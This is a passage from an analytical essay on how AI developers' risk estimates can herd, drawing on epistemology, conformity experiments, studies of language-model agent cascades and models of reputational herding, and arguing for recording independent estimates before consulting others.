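*EA Concepts*, a draft guide to ideas used in effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), shows this with two equally good weather forecasters. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and says so. Max thought 80%, but after hearing Aaron's figure he reports the average, 70%. Aaron then averages his own 60% with Max's 70% and gets 65%. Both followed the same rule, but Aaron ended up five points lower because Max's figure already included Aaron's estimate. If Max had reported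 80%, both would have reached 70%.

The distortion grows with more people. Suppose three AI developers estimate the chance that a planned model will cause a catastrophe, and their own estimates are 2%, 5% and 20%, which average 9%. They report one after another, and each of the later two reports the average of its own estimate and all the reports it has heard. The second developer reports the average of 2% and 5%, which is 3.5%. The third reports the average of 2%, 3.5% and 20%, which is 8.5%.

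| Developer | Own estimate | Reported estimate | Weight of its own estimate in the average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% | 2/3 |
| Second | 5% | 3.5% | 2/9 |
| Third | 20% | 8.5% | 1/9 |
| Average | 9% | 4.7% | |

A regulator who averages the three reports gets 4.7%, about half the average of the developers' own estimates. The first developer's estimate makes up all of its own report and half of each of the other two, so it accounts for two thirds of the regulator's average. The most worried developer's estimate makes up only a third of the last report, and so a ninth of the regulator's average. If the developers had agreed not to release a model whose average estimate exceeds 6%, they would release this one, even though the average of their own estimates is above that limit.

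Nobody chose to favor the first developer, but the combined risk depends on who reported first. The same three sets of evidence give an average of 4.7% in the original order. In the opposite order, the reports would be 20%, 12.5% and 11.5%, with an average of 14.7%.

Adding developers doesn't solve the problem. If n developers report in this way, the first one's estimate has a weight in the average of

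(n + 1) / 2n

which is 60% for five developers and 54% for twelve, and never drops below half. Measured by the effective number of estimates, and assuming that the developers' own errors are independent and equally large, five reports are worth 2.4 independent estimates and twelve are worth 2.9. The total never reaches 3.5, even with a thousand developers.

A more careful third developer might realize that the second had already averaged in the first one's figure, work out the second's own estimate (twice 3.5% minus 2% is 5%), and reach the correct average of 9%. But if it reported 9%, a regulator who averaged the three reports would still get 4.8%. The regulator could recover the original estimates by the same arithmetic, but only if it knew the exact order of the reports and the rule each developer used. It is far easier for developers to report their own original estimates.

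Even if every developer reports honestly, the group must still decide how to combine the estimates. In a vote on the 6% limit, the first two developers would favor release and outvote the third, even if only the third had found the real danger. Averaging takes account of how worried the third developer is, but gives it a reason to exaggerate. By reporting 53% instead of 20%, it could raise the average to 20%, the figure it actually believes. It would gain nothing by exaggerating before a vote, because it can only vote no.

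### Keeping two estimates side by side

Someone who defers to others can still honestly report their own estimate. Lewis argues for a very strong form of deference in belief, under which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any equally reliable person. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who have discussed all the evidence and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of such trees would make smaller errors than either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should each move to 60%.

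If Adam moved back up a little because he finds the shape of the leaves so convincing, he would be counting that evidence twice, since it is already the reason he said 80%. He would be making the same error as the three developers, but on his own.

Even so, Lewis's position does not require Adam to tell other people 60%. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's probability "by my lights" from their probability all things considered. It recommends reporting the first in public, which is usually more helpful because other people can combine it with their own. The second is mostly for private use. In the example of three developers, the third could say that it puts the risk at 20% on its own evidence and at 9% after hearing the others, and then act on the 9%.

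A developer can therefore defer in belief without causing herding, as long as it keeps its own estimate and reports it. The harm comes from letting its all-things-considered estimate replace its own estimate in its records and public statements. This makes the proposal less demanding than the slogan suggests, since a developer can contribute a separate estimate without believing that everyone else is wrong.

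*Independent impression*, an encyclopedia-style entry, traces the distinction to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in the opinions of others. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended that people explicitly separate impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves from beliefs that also drew on other people's impressions.

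Robin Hanson, an economist, liked the recommendation but doubted that the line between impressions and beliefs was clear. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, and another vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, does each have an impression or a belief? AI developers would face this difficulty constantly, because their engineers read the same papers, move between companies and study rivals' test reports. A workable rule might let a developer use a rival's evidence in its own estimate, but not the rival's conclusion. The developer could count a published experiment in which a model failed to help amateurs grow a virus, but not the rival's announcement that the model is safe. Developers' estimates would still be correlated because they share sources, but deference would not add to that correlation.

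Keeping the two numbers apart also makes it possible to learn whose judgment is good. *Impression track records* discusses the suggestion that people who keep score of their accuracy mostly score their final beliefs, and might do better to score their impressions, meaning their own estimates before deferring to anyone. If five developers all report 9% after consulting one another, they will all look equally accurate later. A record of their own estimates could show that one of them has repeatedly spotted problems the others missed, so the group could give that developer's view more weight next time. For catastrophes, such a record would have to rest on smaller questions, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month.

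Deferring in action while reporting one's own estimate seems to be uncommon, even among people who recommend it. Two people who discussed the draft of *EA Concepts* agreed that it was rare in practice. One suggested a stock phrase for pausing a conversation to say what one had thought before it began. Companies could more easily write down their estimates before consulting anyone, though those estimates might not be honest.

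### Accepting a claim without believing it

L. J. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) draws a distinction that helps explain how a developer could honestly act as if a model were too dangerous to release while saying that it probably isn't. In Cohen's view, belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is a policy that a person adopts voluntarily and does not come in degrees. He asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror who feels sure that the defendant did it may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that the prosecution has not proved it.

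A developer that defers in action treats the model as too dangerous to release. It can do so while believing that the chance of catastrophe is only 2%, and it misleads nobody if it clearly distinguishes its decision from its estimate. A norm about action is also easier to obey than a norm about belief, because a company can decide to stop a release, but its researchers cannot decide to find their own test results unconvincing.

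Cohen also asks whether we should presume that people's assertions express what they believe or what they accept. The same question arises when a developer announces that its model poses an acceptable risk. The developer may be reporting what its researchers found, or stating a position that its managers have agreed to defend. A regulator who wants a separate estimate needs the researchers' findings but may well get the managers' position instead.

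Accepting a claim can also change the estimate a developer reports. Cohen holds that people who accept some claims commit themselves to accepting whatever they see follows from them, which is not true of belief. A developer that has accepted that a model is too dangerous may therefore feel bound to say the same to investors and courts, where a published estimate of 2% could look like a contradiction. The developer can remove the contradiction by stating both the estimate and the reason for deferring. But raising the estimate to match the decision is simpler, and a developer that does so has begun to defer in belief.

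### What honest reports cannot supply

Honest reports are only as good as the evidence behind them, and if everyone takes the same action, nobody learns how the alternative would have turned out. Weatherall and O'Connor's model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* shows how much harm this can do. The scientists in the model honestly share their data with their neighbors in a network and draw the correct conclusions from the data they receive, but they also prefer to do what their neighbors are doing.

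Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as two medical treatments. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, with a success rate of 55% in the main simulations, but the scientists don't know this and begin with random opinions about both. In every round, each scientist tries its chosen action five times, shares the results, and updates its beliefs. To choose, it adds a bonus for conformity to the success rate it expects. If a of its neighbors chose A in the last round and b chose B, the value it puts on A is

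k(a − b) + expected success rate of A

and the value of B is the same with a and b swapped. The number k measures how much the scientist cares about conforming.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran thousands of simulations with groups of ten scientists connected at random. Without conformity, 96% of the groups came to agree that B was better and used it. A very weak preference for conformity (k = 0.0005) made almost no difference. With a stronger preference (k = 0.1), only 55% of the groups settled on B, little better than chance, while 44% settled on A and 1% split. Everyone did the same thing in about 99% of the groups, but everyone also believed the same thing in only about 16%, so many groups that appeared to agree privately disagreed.

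The formula shows why a k of 0.1 is so damaging. If a scientist has four neighbors who all use A, the conformity penalty for switching to B is 0.8, but B's real advantage is only 0.05. The scientist will stay with A even when it knows that B is better, so it never produces the data that might convince its neighbors. With a k of 0.0005, the penalty is only 0.004, so a scientist that knows B is better will switch. Strict deference in action resembles a k of 0.1, since a developer that has promised to obey the group will not act on its own evidence, however strong.

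Conformity did more harm when there were more options. With k at 0.5 and five actions, one of them better than the rest, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as by chance. Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time. Groups also did better when scientists had fewer connections. When k was 0.1 and each scientist saw only two neighbors in a ring, 87% of groups settled on the better action, compared with 57% when a central scientist was also connected to everyone.

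This is a serious objection to deferring in action, but honest reporting partly answers it. The scientists in the model copy what their neighbors did in the last round. They don't ask what their neighbors believe, and they never vote. In some outcomes, every member of a close-knit subgroup knows that B is better but still uses A because the others do. A vote based on members' own estimates would switch such a subgroup to B at once. It would not help a group whose members all stopped trying B before learning much about it, because their votes would rest on little evidence, all of it old.

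Similarly, AI developers who all hold back can report their estimates honestly for years without observing what happens after a release. Weatherall and O'Connor tested a partial remedy by letting scientists occasionally ignore conformity and follow their beliefs. A little of this experimentation barely changed the results, but more of it made groups increasingly likely to reach accurate beliefs. In groups where everyone was connected to everyone else, strong conformity combined with experimentation could even improve behavior, because some scientists held minority views long enough to test them.

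Developers cannot copy this remedy directly, since even an occasional release of model weights is enough to do the damage. But they can test a model in a contained setting, where only staff and selected outsiders have access. There they can find out whether the model gives an amateur useful help with a pathogen, how quickly skilled attackers get past its safeguards, and how much it speeds up a laboratory's medical research. A developer can run these tests and report the results while keeping its promise not to release the model.

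Contained tests are much less informative about how the rest of the world would respond. Nobody can find out in a laboratory how many people would try to misuse the model or whether defenders would adapt in time. If half the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared misjudgment about the outside world, even unlimited testing leaves a 7.9% chance that the developers approve a release worth −1. Releasing a model to a few customers can reduce the remaining error, but the customers a developer selects are probably not the people it most needs to worry about.

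The simulations also have limits as evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor regard the general harm from conformity as robust within this kind of model, because it appeared for almost all the settings they tried, but they treat their other findings as possibilities for further study. The simulated scientists conform only because they like to, whereas developers would be deferring to prevent a disaster. No action in the model does irreversible harm, so the simulations measure the harm from conformity but leave out its main benefit.

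### Adding a conformity norm to an existing herd

The case for the principle of conformity assumes that actors are otherwise willing to act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper that preceded the 2016 article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas wrote that the curse may partly offset a strong existing tendency to follow the herd or defer to authority. In that case, they added, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

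The five-developer model can quantify the comparison. Suppose developers are already too timid, perhaps because they fear blame, and each favors release only if its estimate exceeds 1. The table shows the effect of adding a majority vote.

| | Harmful release (−1) goes ahead | Good release (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased developers, any one can release | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Unbiased developers, majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
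| Timid developers, any one can release | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| Timid developers, majority vote | 0.01% | 50% |

The vote is well worth having for unbiased developers. Timid developers already behave much as if they had adopted the principle of conformity, so for them the vote prevents fewer mistakes and stops almost half of the good releases. The vote might still be worth having if a harmful release would be catastrophic. But if the harms and benefits are similar in size and equally common, the group does better without it.

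AI developers may not be timid, since commercial pressure pushes them to be bold. If they are following one another towards release, a majority vote will approve what most of them are already doing.

Unilateral action seems to have worked out well in the past, possibly because societies were too deferential. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that humanity was lucky. Such luck would be unlikely across many independent cases, but they reply that the cases may not be independent. Generations of inventors and dissidents may in effect have made one large bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed. If so, the past record is no reason to reject the principle now. We can't tell from the record alone which explanation is right.

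By 2016 Bostrom and colleagues had cut much of this discussion, including their concession that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They kept the main concession, that complying with the principle would worsen any existing bias against acting alone. They expect the strength of that bias to vary by field, and they defend the principle in fields where the curse is stronger than the bias. They suggest that science, which now rewards originality, may have become such a field.

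In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein argues that this is far too generous to the principle. Powerful forces already hold back people who would act alone. They include reflexive conformity, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and, above all, the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. Hornbein thinks a general norm of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress. Hornbein allows that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for extra caution, but holds that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning people who act alone are at most a minor part of the problem. Hornbein therefore concludes that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should explain the specific harm it would do.

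Hornbein's historical examples are weaker than the argument. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied authorities whose aims were entirely different from theirs, while the principle of conformity is for people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. One commenter made the same point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Ignaz Semmelweis, another of Hornbein's examples, fits better. He introduced hand washing at a Vienna maternity clinic in 1847, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply from about 10%, but colleagues elsewhere rejected the practice. However, he tried it in one clinic and could have stopped the next day, so a norm limited to irreversible steps would not have applied to him.

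The researchers surveyed on existential risk disagreed widely, so the claim that AI's dangers are already well understood is hard to accept. Hornbein's call for specific harms is more convincing. A developer that asks a rival to hold back should be able to say what it expects to go wrong and how likely that is, which means reporting its own estimate. If it can only say that most other developers are holding back, the rival learns nothing about the model.

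As a fuller remedy, the 2013 paper considers removing both the bias towards acting alone and the bias towards conformity. Deferring in action while reporting one's own estimate is an attempt to do this. It restrains developers where one mistaken release is enough to cause harm and leaves them free to disagree where disagreement is useful. But it works only if developers who have agreed to act together can still form and state a view that differs from the group's.

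## Do people keep their own judgment when they can see what others think?

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have run experiments, mostly with students and small payments, on whether people keep their own view when they know the group's. Subjects often went along with the group in public, but less often in private. In some games they trusted their own evidence more than they should have. They were much worse at noticing when other people had partly copied their views from one another.

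### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory of information cascades with a guessing game. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random and privately showed each of six students one ball from it, putting the ball back each time. The students then guessed the urn aloud, one after another, and earned two dollars for a correct guess. A ball points to the correct urn two times in three, so two matching guesses at the start should set off a cascade. In theory, one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn.

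Seventy-two students took part. In 56 rounds of the first version of the game, earlier guesses favored one answer strongly enough to justify a cascade, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. In each of the other 15, at least one student did not follow the earlier guesses.

Players who went against the others were usually wrong to do so. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind to estimate when following others would have earned players more. When players would have done better to go against their own signal, most still followed it. The average player switched only when the odds that their own signal was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In the 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker calculated that players in these situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than they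 would have by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found the same bias but thought it was smaller than Weizsäcker had. He had estimated the reliability of the players' signals from the data, even though the true figures were public. Chance variation in those estimates can make good choices look like mistakes. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues showed this by simulating players who held correct beliefs and made only occasional mistakes. When following others was right, these players made the better choice 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method estimated 61%.

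Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments. They found that real players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. The average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to one. Players earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them, but this isn't comparable with the 53% because the two percentages measure different things. If the best choice wins 70% of the time, even a coin toss earns 71% as much.

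AI developers who behaved like these players would start cascades a little later than the theory predicts. If two rivals have released and a third developer's own test shows danger, its choice would depend on how accurate the tests are. If tests are right 70% of the time, the odds are 2.3 to one that its own test is wrong, and the average player would follow the rivals. If tests are right 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to one, and the average player would be slightly more likely to trust their own test. Waiting longer to follow helps the developers who choose later. With 60% tests, 31% of cascades are wrong if developers start following once one choice leads by two, but 23% are wrong if they wait for a lead of three.

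### Do people notice copying?

People who stubbornly favor their own judgment still have to decide how much weight to give a run of identical choices. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, by Richardson, Davis and Keil, describes experiments by Xie and Hayes in which people watched several informants guess the contents of an urn, either privately or after hearing one another's guesses. When all the informants agreed, participants trusted them equally in both cases. When asked to compare the two procedures directly, 35% to 40% of participants argued that private guesses were more informative, another 35% to 40% argued the opposite, and about a quarter thought it made no difference.

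Richardson and colleagues suspected that people would be more careful if they had a social reason to doubt the informants. They told 238 people recruited online about a team of five choosing between two model airplanes. Privately, four members preferred the blue design and one preferred the yellow. The one who preferred yellow voted first, in public. Participants then predicted what the other four would say and what they would believe.

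When the story described the first speaker as very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to switch to yellow in public, and 52 expected all four to switch. Without that description, only 46 of 120 expected any switch. In both versions, about three quarters of participants thought all four teammates would still privately believe in blue. Participants themselves mostly favored blue, even when they expected the team to choose yellow.

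In a second experiment, 246 people saw only the public votes, which were all for yellow. They leaned towards yellow, but less strongly if the first speaker was popular (2.4 points above the midpoint of a 20-point scale, compared with 3.7). In a third experiment, the lone supporter of yellow spoke last. Almost everyone expected him to keep his private belief, but roughly half expected him to vote blue in public if he was popular, and about two thirds expected this if he was not.

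These experiments measured what people expect of an imaginary team, so they don't show how often real teams behave that way. They are more useful as evidence about observers, such as a regulator watching AI companies. An observer would probably become suspicious if the largest company announced that a kind of model was safe and smaller ones then agreed. If five companies of similar standing made the same announcement in turn, the observer might well treat them as five independent opinions, although a cascade can start just as easily among equals.

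Copying is harder to correct for when several people speak at once. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) gave each of 168 London students a private number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 coin tosses. Each student saw all earlier entries and had to estimate the sum of their own number and those of everyone who had moved before them. When students moved one at a time, each needed only to add their number to the last entry, and three quarters did so. The group earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring one another.

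In the other version, four students moved at a time. Each student in the second round should add the four first-round entries to their own number, so all four second-round entries include the same four first-round numbers. A third-round student who adds up the second-round entries counts every first-round number four times, and must subtract the first-round total three times to correct this. About 35% of third-round students subtracted something, which surprised the researchers. But most didn't, and later entries became far too extreme. On average, students would have earned more by ignoring everybody else.

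The paper is preliminary, and adding up coin tosses is not much like judging a dangerous AI model. Still, companies that publish risk reports in batches, after reading the previous batch, are closer to the four-at-a-time game than to a single line. The result also fits with Weizsäcker's finding that people trust others too little, because people can do that and still be misled by repetition. A third-round student who added all eight earlier entries would count each first-round number five times. A student who gave each entry only half the weight it seemed to deserve would still count each first-round number two and a half times.

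### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Risk estimates usually come on a scale, so people can adjust theirs toward others' without copying outright. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw no other answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer in their group. Those who saw the average or the individual answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their average did not become noticeably more accurate.

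Close agreement can mislead anybody who takes it as a sign of accuracy. Confidence can also spread between people. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, a study of people forecasting prices, cites earlier work in which participants who saw how confident others were changed their predictions for the worse.

Individuals often make more accurate estimates after seeing other people's answers. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers, and to 9.8 after the second time. Individual errors can shrink even if the group's average doesn't improve, as with the five developers who each moved halfway to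 their average.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that seeing other people's answers can make a group's average estimate more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed many of them in networks of 40. Each participant made an estimate, saw the average answer of their neighbors, and revised twice. In decentralized networks, where everybody had the same number of neighbors, the group's average became more accurate. In centralized networks, where one person was connected to everybody, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not that made it more accurate.

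In decentralized networks, the average estimate became more accurate because people further from the truth tended to revise their estimates more. Suppose the true risk of an accident is 10% and three developers estimate 10%, 20% and 30%, for an average of 20%. If only the third developer moves halfway to the average, its estimate becomes 25% and the average falls to 18.3%. If only the first developer moves halfway, its estimate becomes 15% and the average rises to 21.7%.

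Exchanging answers helps when the people who resist changing theirs know more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this link by considering how individuals respond to others' answers, instead of counting everyone equally. Students who hardly change their guesses about a quantity may well know something. But an AI company may refuse to change its position because its product is already on sale, in which case its refusal is not evidence that it knows more.

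In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that whether influence helps depends on how the initial estimates are distributed as well as on the structure of the network. Those distributions are often lopsided. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first answers to factual questions typically had a long tail of very high values.

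A made-up example shows how a lopsided distribution can reverse the usual advice. Suppose five developers estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, and the right answer is 3%. Their average is 10%. If one of the four low estimators becomes the central figure and the others move halfway towards that developer's estimate, the average falls to between 5.5% and 7%, which is closer to the truth. If the outlier becomes the central figure, the average rises to 25%. A central figure chosen at random helps four times out of five. But if the right answer is 40%, because only one developer found the real danger, the same four cases increase the group's error. Developers judging a new kind of hazard can't know in advance which situation they are in.

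In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang studied real-world forecasts on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including the current consensus, put less weight on their own knowledge. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it contained less private knowledge. Users who choose to look may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang worked with the website to hide the information for randomly selected stocks. The consensus was more accurate when users could not see other people's forecasts. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding earlier forecasts from users until they had made their own.

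This is the best evidence so far for asking AI developers to report their estimates before reading one another's. It matches the earlier example of three developers who averaged in each other's figures. Earnings forecasters have a large advantage over AI developers because the company announces its earnings within weeks and everyone learns who was right.

### What people believe after they comply

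None of these experiments shows whether people who go along with a group still privately disagree. Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s came closer, because the right answer was obvious. A student heard several others say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, then had to answer too. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), with 123 students, about 37% of the students' answers on those trials followed the wrong majority. People judging alone made almost no mistakes.

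In one variation, the student heard the others' answers but wrote down their own privately. Wrong answers fell to about one in eight. Most of the conformity had therefore come from students who could still see which line was right but went along with the group in public. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, since some students may have begun to doubt what they saw.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, gave the two motives for conforming the names that psychologists still use. People conform under informational influence because they think others may know better, and under normative influence because they don't want to stand out. Either can lead to the same answer. *A normative theory of luck* concludes that a popular choice may come to depend on beliefs that people express but nobody privately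 holds. A regulator who learns that five developers agree would want to know which motive was at work, because only developers under normative influence would still have a different private estimate that the regulator could ask for.

Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students judge the lengths of lines while a supposed group gave wrong answers. Some students wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others thought. Those who wrote it on a sheet of paper that they would later throw away conformed much less than those who wrote nothing, even though nobody else would see the sheet. Those who wrote on a pad and erased each answer at once also conformed less, but the effect was weaker.

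The experiment supports having developers record their estimates before they consult anyone. But in both Asch's and Deutsch and Gerard's studies, the majority was always wrong on the trials that tested conformity, so students who stuck to their own answers always did well. In the urn games, the majority was often right, and sticking to their own view cost players money. An early written estimate may therefore make a developer slower to accept good evidence from a rival. Separately recording a second estimate, made after weighing everything, including others' views, should help, because the developer can then change its mind without disowning the first.

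A developer that goes along with a decision it disagrees with may also spend months defending it. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) suggests that defending the decision could change the developer's mind. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, and the researchers then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid one dollar, −0.05 among those paid 20 dollars, and −0.45 among those who had not lied. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie, while students paid only one dollar eased their discomfort by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks.

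On this theory, a developer that joined a voluntary agreement would be more likely to deceive itself than one that obeyed a law. A much larger study has since cast doubt on that difference. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis and many colleagues repeated a later form of the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of essay but was given little choice, and a third freely wrote about something neutral.

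The researchers found no significant difference in attitude between participants who had felt free to refuse and those who hadn't, so they did not find the effect that cognitive dissonance theory predicts. But both groups ended up somewhat more favorable to the position they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay. They may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, or they may have wanted to appear consistent.

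The result that held up is still worrying for AI developers. Whoever writes a company's public explanation for holding back a model, or for releasing it because rivals have released theirs, may come to find that explanation more convincing than the test results justified. The experiment measured attitudes shortly after people wrote a single essay, and nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a year of such writing.

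### Language models that see one another's choices

A developer may also use language models to help judge risk, for instance by having several copies of a model assess whether test results look dangerous. The developer can easily keep the copies apart, unlike employees, but if it lets them see one another's verdicts, it may cause a cascade.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on a task adapted from Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people. Each simulated user, or agent, saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. In some runs the agents did not know what others had done. In others they saw how many recommendations each song had received, sometimes with the most popular songs at the top of the list. The experiment used 168,480 agents.

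When agents saw the counts, their choices moved away from what the same model recommended independently. The average shift, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

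People in Music Lab also herded, but their mistakes tended to shrink. In 15 of 16 groups, the later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than the early ones. The language models showed no consistent correction, and their average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to real music and downloaded it while the models read lyrics. There is also no correct answer about which song to recommend.

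More capable models herded less in this experiment. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its shift away from independent choices was −0.85 when popular songs came first. GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about capability. The researchers gave four copies of a model different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, and had them judge 5,760 invented credit applications. When the copies decided one after another, copies of a small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while copies of large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%.

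Four copies of one model will often reach the same answer separately, so high agreement alone doesn't prove that the later copies were following the first. The effect of speaking order is better evidence. With a small model, the share of approved applications ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on which role went first. Large models varied less but still substantially, though the exact range is unclear because Bajaj and colleagues give it as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another.

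The two experiments may not conflict. Hashemi and colleagues' agents saw only numbers, whereas Bajaj and colleagues' agents read one another's reasoning, and a more capable model writes more persuasive reasons. The credit experiment also used older models that lacked extended reasoning, which was associated with less herding in the song experiment. Wording also affected decisions, as denials by later copies rose by 23% when one copy described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of stating the same facts neutrally.

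Separating the copies eliminated the effect of order, but the result still depended on which model combined their votes. When a small model combined them, the system approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. A large model distinguished better between applicants, approving 75% of the weakest and 90% of the strongest. A developer that uses models to screen for danger would need to keep their verdicts separate and check what happens when it combines them. Copies of one model would still share its blind spots, so a hundred separate verdicts may be little more informative than one.

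### From students to companies

An AI developer has some advantages over the subjects of these experiments. Players in an urn game can't ask the previous player what color they drew, but a developer can ask a rival for its test results, repeat the test, or pay an outside laboratory to run a different one. It also has months to do so, while the subjects had to decide within minutes and many got no chance to learn from their mistakes.

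Other differences make independent judgment harder. Most of the economic experiments paid people for being right, while a company also earns money by releasing early and avoids blame by doing what its rivals do. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that similar individual incentives can make groups more conformist and less accurate. A company's lawyers may add to the pressure to conform. If a developer records a risk of 20%, releases the model because its rivals consider it safe, and somebody is hurt, the record could end up in court, a more serious consequence than the brief embarrassment Asch's students risked.

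The experiments apply most directly to the people inside a company. A developer's estimate starts with individual researchers who read the same results, talk to one another, and present their conclusions to managers. If the head of the company gives an opinion first, the meeting resembles Richardson and colleagues' team, in which a popular member spoke first. Researchers may then keep their doubts to themselves, and the company will report a single number that doesn't reflect those doubts. Asking each researcher for a written estimate before the meeting would take little effort, and the findings of Deutsch and Gerard and of Da and Huang suggest that it would preserve information.

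Nobody has run such an experiment on whole companies, let alone on rival companies deciding about catastrophic risks. The laboratory results make it plausible that people can go along with a group and still keep a different estimate, at least for a short time and when they can state it privately. We can't infer from them how long that estimate lasts when the same people must meet every few weeks, defend a common decision in public, and answer for it if it goes wrong.

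## Have committees kept honest dissent alongside common action?

Members of central banks, intelligence agencies and aviation regulators have long had to settle on one decision, defend it in public, and meet again a few weeks later. No laboratory can reproduce these conditions. Some of these bodies also ask members to record their own views, and outsiders can use archives and official inquiries to compare those views with what the members did. The comparison is easier to interpret with some idea of what leads members to report views closer to the group's or further from them.

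### Sharing the blame

People who make decisions for others may agree with one another to protect their reputations, regardless of the evidence. In the model in Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who care about their reputations in the labor market will, under some conditions, copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. The person in charge of safety at an AI company could have the same incentive.

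Suppose the safety chiefs of two developers judge the same kind of AI model, one after the other. Each chief is equally likely to be a good judge or a poor one, and neither knows which. A poor judge's test is no better than a coin toss. A good judge's test is right 70% of the time, and if both chiefs are good judges, their tests always agree. The idea behind this assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, is that good judges each observe a piece of the same truth, while poor judges observe unrelated noise. Investors later learn whether the model was safe, and use both chiefs' statements to work out how good a judge each chief is.

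The first chief says the model is safe, but the second chief's test shows danger. If investors take every statement as an honest report of a test, they will put these probabilities on the second chief being a good judge:

| What the second chief says | Model turns out safe | Model turns out dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, like the first chief | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| Dangerous | 20.0% | 46.7% |

Agreeing is better for the second chief's reputation in both columns. Even if the model is dangerous, the second chief looks better for sharing the first chief's mistake than for correctly disagreeing. Two good judges never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one chief is a poor judge, whereas a shared mistake may only mean that the evidence would have misled even good judges. Moreno de Barreda calls this sharing the blame.

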